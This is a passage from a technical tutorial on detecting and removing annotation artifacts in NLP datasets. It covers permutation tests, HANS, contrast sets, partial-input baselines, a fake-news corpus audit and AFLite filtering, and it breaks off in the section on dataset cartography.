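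Serrano and colleagues test this with whole sentences from the existing test set. For a given word, they compare a classifier's accuracy on the usual-label and unusual-label examples. The null hypothesis is that the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, whereas a classifier that relies on the word should do better on the first. Relying on the word raises accuracy on the two groups combined, so the combined accuracy would not reveal the problem.

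They compute the p-value with a permutation test, which enumerates every way of distributing the classifier's correct answers over the examples. The p-value is the share of these arrangements in which the usual-label group has at least as many correct answers as it really had. Suppose a word occurs in ten test examples, seven of which have the usual label, and the classifier gets only those seven right. There are 120 ways to place seven correct answers among ten examples, and only one puts them all in the usual-label group, so p = 1/120, or about 0.008.

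Serrano and colleagues pooled the 50 words with the highest z for each label, again excluding function words, to avoid a separate test for every word. An example that was usual for one of its words and unusual for another went into both groups. They tested RoBERTa-large and LSTMs without pretraining. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. QNLI is the dataset about whether a sentence answers a question.

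| Dataset | p-values for RoBERTa-large (three runs) | p-value for an LSTM (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ |
| QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

The evidence of bias is very strong in every case except RoBERTa on QNLI. The LSTM was trained on the same QNLI data and was clearly biased, so the data did contain cues a model could learn. Pretraining may have kept RoBERTa from learning them, though the two models also differ in architecture.

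As with the z-test, a tiny p-value does not mean a large effect. With 5,000 examples in each group and an overall accuracy of 90%, a gap of six points would give a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The gap could also have another cause, since examples with unusual labels may be harder or of lower quality. Photo captions rarely reveal what someone's favourite thing is, so an SNLI hypothesis with "favorite" should nearly always be neutral, and Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the exceptions are poor examples. Their method's great advantage is that it needs no new test set, which would probably have undetected biases of its own.

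### Hard subsets and HANS

To measure how badly a shortcut fails, a tester needs enough examples on which it gives the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues got them by keeping only the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier labelled incorrectly, which they called the "hard" subset. That classifier scores 0% on this subset by construction, so another classifier that uses the same cues should do much worse on it than on the full test set.

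Selecting examples this way also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test pairs are mislabelled, and the hypothesis-only classifier matches the official label on 720 pairs, including only ten of the mislabelled ones. The hard subset then has 280 pairs, 40 of them mislabelled. A perfect reader using no shortcut would score 95% on the full test set but 86% on the hard subset.

HANS avoids this problem because McCoy and colleagues generated its sentences from templates and knew the correct labels in advance. It targets three rules, each a special case of the one before. The last column shows how many MNLI training pairs agree with the rule and how many contradict it.

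| Rule | When it predicts entailment | Where it fails | MNLI pairs for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is a run of consecutive words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
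| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

For each rule, HANS has five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, with 1,000 pairs per template. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a classifier could not reject a hypothesis just for being implausible, like "The book read the student." They also used only verbs that occur in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction they needed. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

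All four networks were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment. When the correct answer was non-entailment, they mostly scored below 10%, far worse than guessing. BERT had some partial successes, but they were oddly specific. On premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it scored 49% when the hypothesis was the if-clause ("The doctor resigned") but 0% when it was the main clause ("The lawyer danced").

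Unlike the classifiers, people are about equally accurate on entailments and non-entailments. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS (75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments), and three linguists averaged 97%. In another study, Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Some of its sentences are easy to misread. For example, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary".

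McCoy and colleagues also retrained the networks on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same templates. All of them then did very well on HANS except one, which ignores word order and failed on items that depend on it. The others had evidently been able to learn the distinctions. But the extra data could also create new shortcuts. When passive premises appeared only in non-entailed pairs in the added data, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

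### Contrast sets and consistency

HANS works only for rules that someone has already thought of. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets to test classifiers whose shortcuts are unknown. Experts create these sets by slightly editing existing test items. One item asks which event came first in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the answer. A rule based on one of the unchanged words gives the same answer to both versions, so it must get one wrong. In terms of the sensitivity argument, the experts add neighbours to the test data.

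"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, made by experts who edited test items slightly, usually so that the correct label changed. It estimates that a person can write about 1,000 such items in a week for many common benchmarks. Models were up to 25% less accurate on the edited items than on the originals, even though the experts had not looked for edits that would fool a particular model. They avoided this because the results would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

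A classifier counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item right. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, point out that this score is hard to interpret without the accuracy. When each contrast set has one original item and one edited version, a classifier with accuracy a (as a fraction) whose mistakes fall at random would be consistent on about a² of the pairs. A classifier that always gives the same answer to both versions gets one right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. The table gives their figures for four of the original contrast sets, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

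| Task | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistency with random mistakes (%) | Pairs with exactly one item right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentences | 150 | 55.3 | 17.3 | 30.6 | 76 |
| Deciding whether an argument supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 217 | 88.0 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 18 |
| Applying a background passage to a new situation (ROPES) | 974 | 40.1 | 17.6 | 16.1 | 45 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 646 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 36 |

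The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same consistency, but the parser's is far below what random mistakes would give. The parser was right on exactly one version in about three-quarters of its pairs, as expected from a system that does not react to the edit. This fits Gardner and colleagues' 2021 suggestion that the parser relied on how often a verb and a preposition go together.

Johnson and Marasović express the same comparison as a probability, which they call relative consistency. For n pairs and k correct answers, they count all the ways of distributing the correct answers over the 2n items. The number of ways that make exactly c pairs fully correct is

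C(n, c) × C(n − c, k − 2c) × 2^(k − 2c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. Dividing by C(2n, k) gives the probability of c. Relative consistency is the total probability of all values up to the one observed. It is close to 0% for the parser and between 95% and 98% for the other three models.

A high value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation treats all items as equally difficult even though the two versions of an item share most of their text. A difficult passage will often lead to two wrong answers and an easy one to two right answers, which raises consistency even if the model has no special ability to follow the edit. Johnson and Marasović also had to estimate accuracy partly from the full original test set, so the figures are approximate. Contrast sets also have a more basic limit, which their inventors acknowledge. A model that fails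 one has the label boundary wrong near that item, but a model that passes may still have it wrong there, because nobody can write out every possible edit.

### When challenge sets disagree

Two tests of the same shortcut can give very different results. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and measured its accuracy on non-entailments with high word overlap. It scored 56.2% on those in HANS but 93.6% on those in MNLI's development set, where high overlap meant that more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%. The HANS scores suggest that both classifiers rely heavily on overlap, while the MNLI scores suggest that RoBERTa-large hardly does.

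Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the other things HANS requires. Its non-entailments depend on passives and on adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. A classifier may fail on them because it hasn't learned how these constructions work, even if it gives overlap no undue weight. A test that changes the label while keeping the overlap has to change something else, and the score then depends on that too.

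The MNLI figure has the opposite weakness, because those pairs come from the same source as the training data and contain the same artifacts. About half of the full-overlap exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted in the training set have a negation only in the premise, so a classifier could get similar pairs right by using a second shortcut. RoBERTa's 93.6% shows that it doesn't answer "entailment" whenever overlap is high, but not that it understands the sentences.

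### One network, a hundred runs

Scores on HANS also vary by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. Their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS items where the lexical overlap rule misleads, and from 0% to 66% on subject–object swaps alone.

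Scores on the other parts of HANS varied less between runs. For each of the three rules, every run scored at least 93% on the items where the rule gives the right answer. On the misleading items, no run scored above 14% for subsequence or 24% for constituent. Even among the misleading overlap items, no run scored above 4% on passives.

For the misleading overlap items, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 17 points, even when the method is the same. A ten-point gain from one run of a new training method would be very weak evidence of improvement. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 8 points, which is still too large to detect small improvements.

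The 100 runs are also direct evidence that the training data don't determine which rule a network learns. McCoy and colleagues think that many different parameter settings can fit MNLI equally well, and that the one training reaches depends on chance. Juneja and colleagues later analyzed the same 100 networks, as cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They found that the networks that did relatively well on the overlap items and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Longer training might therefore not help a network in the wrong basin, although the gains that Tu and colleagues saw after three passes suggest that many networks could still improve.

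### Newer models

The HANS scores above date from 2019 to 2022, and the best, about 77% to 78% overall, are for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model. In 2023, Johnson and Marasović tested two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, on CondaQA, which asks questions about passages containing a negation. They fine-tuned both models in the ordinary way and paired each passage with a version with the negation removed. The smaller model answered 67% of the questions correctly and was consistent on 42% of the pairs. The larger one, with three billion parameters, reached 77% and 61%. If their mistakes fell at random, the models would be consistent on 45% and 59% of the pairs, so most of the gain in consistency would be expected from the higher accuracy.

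Research on language models not fine-tuned on a labelled dataset of this kind suggests that a model can process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, yet adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. The later attention layers, which pass information between words, promoted words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" for "not an amphibian". Restricting those layers raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 45% to as much as 66%.

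## Auditing with models that see only part of the input

HANS and contrast sets test a trained classifier, but someone has to write them. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that is given only part of each input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. It takes less work to build because it requires only the dataset. If the task needs both sentences, the baseline should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

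### Hypothesis-only accuracy

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep. In NLI this is usually the hypothesis, and for multiple-choice questions it could be the answer options alone.
2. Delete everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training set.
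4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

The auditor then compares the accuracy with the majority-class score, the share of test examples that have the most common label. Giving an ordinary NLI classifier a hypothesis with no premise would be easier than training a partial-input model, but the classifier's answer could come from a shortcut or just from the unfamiliar format. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), the classifier has never had such an input.

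Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Given only the hypotheses, it correctly classified 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, 53.9% of MNLI's matched pairs and 52.3% of its mismatched pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%. The researchers concluded that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI correctly, but this overstates the artifacts' effect because guessing alone would get a third right. If some hypotheses fully reveal their label and the classifier guesses on the rest, the revealing hypotheses make up about half of SNLI and 31% of MNLI's matched pairs.

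Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives its accuracy on the development sets.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers, for a given label | 33.8 | 69.2 | 35.4 |
| SPR | Templates | 65.3 | 86.2 | 20.9 |
| MNLI (matched) | Workers, for a given label | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20.1 |
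| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 50.4 | 66.6 | 16.2 |
| FN+ | Automatic word replacement | 56.8 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| JOCI | Programs that generate inferences | 57.7 | 61.6 | 3.9 |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 75.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0 |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced by names or nouns | 50.2 | 50.2 | 0 |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 40.2 | 40.2 | 0 |

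The gain is largest on SNLI, whose workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, but the collection method does not explain the whole ranking. A program generated SPR's hypotheses, such as "Experts were sentient", yet the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on its test set, higher than the best published result for a model that also read the premise (80.6%). The gain can also depend on the split. On SciTail, it was 16 points on the development set but 6.5 on the test set.

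If a model that sees only the hypotheses beats the baseline, the hypotheses carry information about the label, but the auditor still has to find out what that information is. In FN+, few common words were strongly tied to a label. The model probably relied on ungrammatical sentences left by bad replacements, a cue that a list of words would miss. In the samples that Poliak and colleagues read, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed.

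Hypothesis-only classifiers can also reveal whether two datasets share cues, as they did for SNLI and GPT-4's hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models' hypotheses share cues.

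### Cues that a partial-input model cannot see

A partial-input score is a lower bound on how much the visible part reveals about the label, because a better model or more training data might find more. The choice of model matters little for SNLI, where fastText reached 67.0%, Poliak and colleagues' network 69.0% and Feng and colleagues' BERT 70.1%. The amount and quality of data can matter more. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared several ways of collecting hypotheses and found lower hypothesis-only scores with its new methods than with the standard one. But it cautions that all its training sets were fairly small and that the new data may have been worse. A low score in a pilot study is therefore weak evidence that new instructions have removed the cues.

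Even an ideal partial-input model would miss cues that require both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues show this by putting the code word A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis, with the combination determining the label.

| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
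| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Suppose the dataset consists only of these nine combinations. Each code word occurs once with each label, so hypothesis-only and premise-only models cannot beat chance, but a model that sees both words can memorise the table and label every example correctly. The z-test would not flag the code words either, because they satisfy the competency assumption exactly, so a dataset can pass both checks and still contain a trivial shortcut.

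SICK may be a real example of a dataset with artifacts that a partial-input model misses. The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues did no better on it than the majority baseline. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation, word overlap and relations such as that between "dog" and "animal" predicted SICK's labels very well. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't measure its word overlap with the premise. The model may also have missed cues in the hypotheses themselves, since it gave every example the majority label.

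Feng and colleagues looked for cross-sentence cues in SNLI by giving the hypothesis-only model one more word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for a model with the whole premise. The net gain equals 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable, since people tend to smile at cameras, so a noun like "camera" is some evidence about whether a boy is crying. But a model that uses this association still doesn't use what the premise says about the boy.

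### Whether the full model ignores the premise

Researchers often took a high hypothesis-only score as evidence that ordinary NLI classifiers ignore the premise, but scores on the hard subset of SNLI only partly support this. Gururangan and colleagues tested three networks that read both sentences, which scored 69% to 73% on the hard subset and 92% to 93% on the remaining pairs. The gap of about 20 points fits their conclusion that the networks relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a network that used only those cues would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs, so all three must have used the premise too.

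Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, reaching 70% accuracy with hypotheses alone and 91% with complete pairs. They then chose test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment. A classifier that used only the hypothesis would still predict contradiction and be wrong.

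The table gives the full model's accuracy on the edited pairs, with 50 pairs for each change of label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment (%) | Changed to neutral (%) | Changed to contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%, so the classifier was clearly using the premise, though less well than its 91% on ordinary pairs would suggest. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for neutral pairs changed to entailment. The classifier got 90% of the entailments made from contradictions right, so new entailments were not difficult in general. Hypotheses written to be neutral usually contain an added detail, and the classifier may have kept treating such details as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. Srikanth and Rudinger's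 main conclusion still holds. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might ignore the context but not that it does.

Editing premises by hand limits such a test to a few hundred examples. Elazar and colleagues automate it by replacing the premise with a random one from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so they take the pairs that a classifier labeled entailment or contradiction and count how often its answer changes. They ran this test on ten datasets for four tasks. They also checked 50 new combinations per dataset by hand, and the answer should have changed in 92% to 100% of them. How much the models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and some models used both parts even where a partial-input baseline scored well. GPT-3's answers changed less often after the replacement when its prompt contained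 more solved examples, although its accuracy improved, so accuracy is a poor measure of this reliance.

But a random premise is usually about a different subject, so a classifier could pass the automatic test by detecting that the topics do not match, without determining what either sentence implies. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises stay on topic, so they are a stricter test.

The difference in accuracy between the partial and the full model cannot replace either test. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark for which people wrote hypotheses to fool trained models in three rounds. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on it, but in the last two rounds RoBERTa did not do much better when given both sentences. The test pairs being too hard is a more likely cause than bad training data, because RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI with the same training data. A small difference can therefore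 occur without strong cues in the hypotheses.

### Tracing a prediction to its cue

The methods so far detect that a cue exists or test a suspected one. Attribution methods help identify unknown cues by tracing a single prediction back to its sources. Feature attribution estimates how much each input word affected the prediction. Instance attribution looks for the training examples that affected it most or, in a simpler version, those whose representations in the network are closest to the test example's.

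Feature attribution and instance attribution each give only part of the explanation. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) therefore proposes training-feature attribution, which finds the influential training examples and then highlights the words or symbols in them that mattered. In the paper's example, a classifier wrongly labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. The method would retrieve the toxic training example "shut up!" and highlight the exclamation mark, a cue that neither older method would make obvious. On benchmarks with known artifacts, the combined method could recover them better than the others, and it also helped people more in a small user study.

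Feng and colleagues' experiment with the last noun includes an SNLI test pair with the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model called it an entailment. Its nearest training examples were all entailments about crying boys, such as "Young boy crying in a stroller" with the hypothesis "A boy is crying". After Feng and colleagues added the word "camera", the model correctly answered "contradiction". The nearest examples were now contradictions whose premises end in "camera", such as "A boy smiles tentatively at the camera" with "a boy is crying". From these neighbours, an auditor can propose the rule that "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis mean contradiction, then count how often the combination occurs with each label in the training set.

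That count is necessary because attributions are approximations. Feng and colleagues warn that a simpler model's explanation can differ from the real model's behaviour, and that this may happen in the strange cases that interest an auditor. A few neighbours could also look alike by chance.

Automatic slice discovery starts from many errors instead of one prediction. A program groups test examples with similar representations and picks out the groups on which the classifier does unusually badly. A person then reads each of these groups to find what its examples have in common. (Dataset cartography, a method for choosing training examples to filter, instead sorts them by the model's behaviour during training.) Slice discovery works poorly for the strongest artifacts, because a shortcut causes errors only on examples whose label differs from the label the shortcut suggests. For a word like "nobody",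 an ordinary test set usually contains no such examples, so there would be no group of errors to find. The method is more useful for weaker cues, or on test data from another source.

### A fake-news corpus that needs no reading

Some cues lie outside the text. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of news articles on which classifiers regularly score above 98%. It has 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma used simple classifiers based on words and word pairs because their weights are easy to inspect.

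A classifier given only each article's subject field reached an F1 of 1.000. The real articles have two subject labels, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others, so the field determines whether an article is real. The text also revealed the source, since 99.2% of the real articles contained the agency's name and almost none of the fake ones did. In an ordinary random test set, 19% of the articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

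Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981 for a classifier that read the title and body. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, including "said", "video" and "getty" (from picture credits), and F1 was still 0.926. The two sources differ in so many features of house style that deleting individual words cannot remove the difference.

The audit also included a small-sample probe, which trains the classifier on a tiny part of the data. With 543 articles, 2% of the training set, F1 was 0.933. With 135 articles it was 0.680, only slightly above the score of about 0.63 from always answering "fake". Quick learning is suspicious in this task because judging whether a report is true normally requires evidence from outside the text. It doesn't prove that the dataset has artifacts, since separating sports reports from recipes would also take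 few examples.

Verma tested what the classifiers had learned by training and testing them on different subject categories. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, regardless of the cut-off. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.948 for the best simple classifier, and from 1.000 to an average of 0.861 over five runs for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT's F1 was above 0.999 on held-out articles from the training categories but 0.26 on the new categories. Much of this drop occurred because the new categories had far fewer fake articles, so the cut-off no longer suited the data. With the original proportions, F1 would have been 0.69. Splitting the data by date caused almost no loss, probably because the outlets' styles had not changed.

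Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. None was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right 56% of the time. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure. The subject-field result doesn't depend on LIAR, and is the clearest evidence that a classifier can score highly on the collection without judging whether an article is true.

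### How builders made "not enough information"

In fact verification, a system reads a claim and some evidence and answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information". Dataset builders often have to create the evidence for the third label themselves. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* investigates what a classifier learns from different ways of doing so. Using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, it compares five kinds of insufficient evidence:

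- a placeholder that says there is no evidence
- an unrelated passage
- sentences from a predictable position in a document
- a near-miss, which shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it
- a passage from a paper cited for the claim that is not the part that settles it

Every version of the test set has 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 claims with insufficient evidence. Only the evidence for the last group differs between versions. The table gives the F1 for "not enough information" achieved by DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT. Two people confirmed that the evidence was insufficient in 54 difficult examples, and the last column gives the share of these that DeBERTa recognised.

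| Insufficient evidence in training | Placeholder test | Unrelated test | Near-miss test | Cited-paper test | Human-checked examples recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Unrelated passage | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 22 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 69 |
| Cited paper | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 68 |
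| All five | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 92 |

The classifier trained on placeholders learned to recognise the placeholder. It scored perfectly on tests that used placeholders but failed even on unrelated passages. On the human-checked examples, it answered "support" 87% of the time, the most harmful error for a fact-checking system. Its score of zero came from only 54 examples, so the true rate could be as high as 6.6%, but that is still far below the 69% for near-miss training. Two other networks also fell from 1.000 to 0.000, as did simple models on two Wikipedia-based datasets.

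Fine-tuning on placeholders can also damage a model that could already do the task. Without fine-tuning, the language model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the human-checked examples, partly because it answered "not enough information" too often. After fine-tuning on placeholders, it recognised 1%.

Human checking ensures that the labels are right, but it doesn't ensure that the examples are free of cues. Another 114 human-checked examples used evidence from the same document as the decisive passage. This evidence averaged 24 tokens, compared with 217 for the near-miss and cited-paper examples. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised 90% of it as insufficient, probably because it had learned to treat short evidence that way. SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, recognised all 114 after training on predictable positions, but this recognition rate was misleading on its own. The model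 answered "not enough information" to almost everything, so when given the decisive evidence for the same claims, it was right only 0.6% of the time.

### An order for the checks

A dataset builder should start with the quickest checks, since a leak such as duplicated text distorts every later result. These checks need little computing time. Verma's 20 experiments with simple classifiers took about twelve minutes on one processor.

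| Check, in order | What a positive finding establishes | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates and train on metadata alone | A model can score well without reading the text | Cues in the text |
| Count words, length and overlap by label, and apply the z-test | Which of these features carry information about the label | Combinations, and features that nobody counted |
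| Train a partial-input baseline on each part, using all the data and then 1–2% of it | How much of the test set a model can solve without the rest, and how quickly it learns to | Cues across both parts, or cues that a better model would find |
| Add a fragment of the missing part | A cue depends on both parts | Other combinations |
| Use attribution on examples that the baselines get right | A candidate cue, which the builder can confirm by counting | Cues that a reader fails to recognise |
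| Replace or edit one part and test a full model | Whether this model responds to that part | How other models behave |
| Test on another source or another way of making the examples | Whether the model's performance depends on how the builder made the data | Sources and methods not included in the test |

The builder can run every check up to attribution during a pilot, while there is still time to change the instructions. If workers wrote the examples for one label differently from the others, or a program generated them, the builder should report partial-input scores for each method of construction, because an average may not reveal that one label is trivial to recognise. The last two checks require a trained model, and the builder has to repeat them for each new model. They are still worth doing, since DistilBERT scored almost perfectly on held-out articles but failed on new subject categories.

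## Removing artifacts by filtering and reweighting

Builders who find artifacts in a finished dataset can rarely afford to collect it again, but they can change how much each existing example counts in training. Filtering removes some examples, while reweighting keeps them all and multiplies the loss on each by a weight. Neither method requires new text or labels. Filtering algorithms can also make a test set harder, but a model may score lower on the filtered set for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

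### How AFLite chooses what to drop

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes examples whose labels simple classifiers predict too easily. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of common-sense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI and several other datasets. Nobody has to name the cues in advance. On SNLI, the procedure has six steps:

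1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside.
2. Run every other example through the network and store the numbers in its last layer before the output. These numbers are the example's embedding, and they stay fixed from here on.
3. Train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, on the embeddings of 50,000 random examples, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
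4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Drop the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than 10,000 of them reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

An earlier kind of adversarial filtering retrained a large network in every round. AFLite retrains only linear classifiers, which makes many rounds practical. Repeated filtering matters because each removal changes which cues still work in the remaining data. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single step with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% on an equally large set from the full procedure.

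AFLite was also tested on artificial data with a planted cue. The points formed two rings, one inside the other, which no linear classifier can separate by position. Three quarters of the points also had extra features that revealed their class. Filtering removed most of this cue but left the task solvable. With the widest gap between the rings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing, while the accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

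With real text, nobody knows which examples depend on a cue. The embeddings come from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, which makes its own predictions by applying a linear layer to them. So a high predictability score means roughly that RoBERTa can easily classify the example after that training. AFLite dropped the SNLI hypothesis "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill", which uses a familiar sign of contradiction. It also dropped "A man smiles", paired with a caption about a man who smiles behind a food stand. A reader who used no shortcuts would find that pair easy too, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove such examples.

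### Training on what AFLite keeps

Le Bras and colleagues tested whether filtering improves a model by training RoBERTa-large separately on all of SNLI, on the 182,000 pairs that AFLite kept, and on 182,000 random pairs. The table gives averages over five runs for some of their tests. NLI Diagnostics contains hand-written pairs grouped by the skill they require, and the stress tests target known weaknesses of NLI models.

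| Test | All of SNLI (%) | Random 182,000 (%) | AFLite's 182,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS non-entailments, lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS non-entailments, subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS non-entailments, constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress tests, typing errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

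Cutting the data at random made the model much worse on HANS, so the gains must come from the filter's choice of examples. The improvement on subsequence items is far larger than the variation between runs. The improvement on constituent items is less certain, because the filtered runs had a standard deviation of 15 points there. Outside HANS, training on the filtered data gave about the same results as training on the full data, and training on the random sample gave the best result on world knowledge.

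The HANS rows include only items where the right answer is "non-entailment". A model could improve on them by answering "entailment" less often overall, even if it still relied on overlap. Filtering left many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so the model may also have learned different default answers. Its accuracy on the entailed half of HANS would help show whether it relies less on overlap or just answers "entailment" less often.

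For image classification, the benefit of filtering did not make up for the lost data. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the best network scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. Le Bras and colleagues think text models are less affected by having fewer examples because they start from strong pretrained networks.

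### Mapping examples by how a model learns them

Dataset cartography sorts examples by how a model's predictions for them change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability p_e that the model gave to an example's correct label after each pass e through the data. With E passes, they define two quantities:

confidence: μ = (p_1 + … + p_E)/E

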